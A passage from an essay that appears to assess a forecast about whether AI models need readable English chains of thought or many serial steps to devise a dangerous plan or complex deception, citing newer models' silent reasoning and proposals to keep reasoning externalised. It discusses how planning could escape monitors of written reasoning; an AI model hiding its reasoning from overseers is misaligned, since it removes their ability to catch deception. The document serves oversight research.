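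The weakest part of the forecast is its estimate of how much serial work a dangerous plan needs. Roger assumed that models before 2030 would have fewer than 2,000 layers and that such a plan would take more than 2,000 serial steps. Roger based the second number on a sense that 2,000 steps "doesn't feel enough" and on a comparison to people, who need minutes, or more than 100,000 neuron steps, to devise a complex deception. But a transformer layer does far more than one neuron can in a single step, and a parallel method might need fewer steps than a person uses. Roger acknowledged that people may need so many steps only because their brains are less efficient than a trained network.

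Roger also listed developments that would make the hypotheses fail, including an architecture with more internal serial steps that outcompeted the existing design, and reinforcement learning strong enough to create a language better than English. GPT-6 Astra's reported loops are a small move toward the first, and the odd vocabulary in some chains of thought might be an early sign of the second.

For the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, the hypothesis about English text has held up well. The hypothesis about a single pass remains untested, and models can now do more without writing. In 2023, Roger knew of no convincing case of a language model doing well on a task that takes an experienced person more than a minute of sequential thought. The estimate for Astra without written reasoning is now 15 to 40 minutes.

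Later proposals aim to engineer readable reasoning more than to predict it. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* suggests looking for designs that make models put more of their reasoning into text, to keep designs that reason in vectors from becoming dominant. If developers adopted such a design, written planning would still depend on the architecture, but people would have chosen that architecture because they wanted to read the plans.
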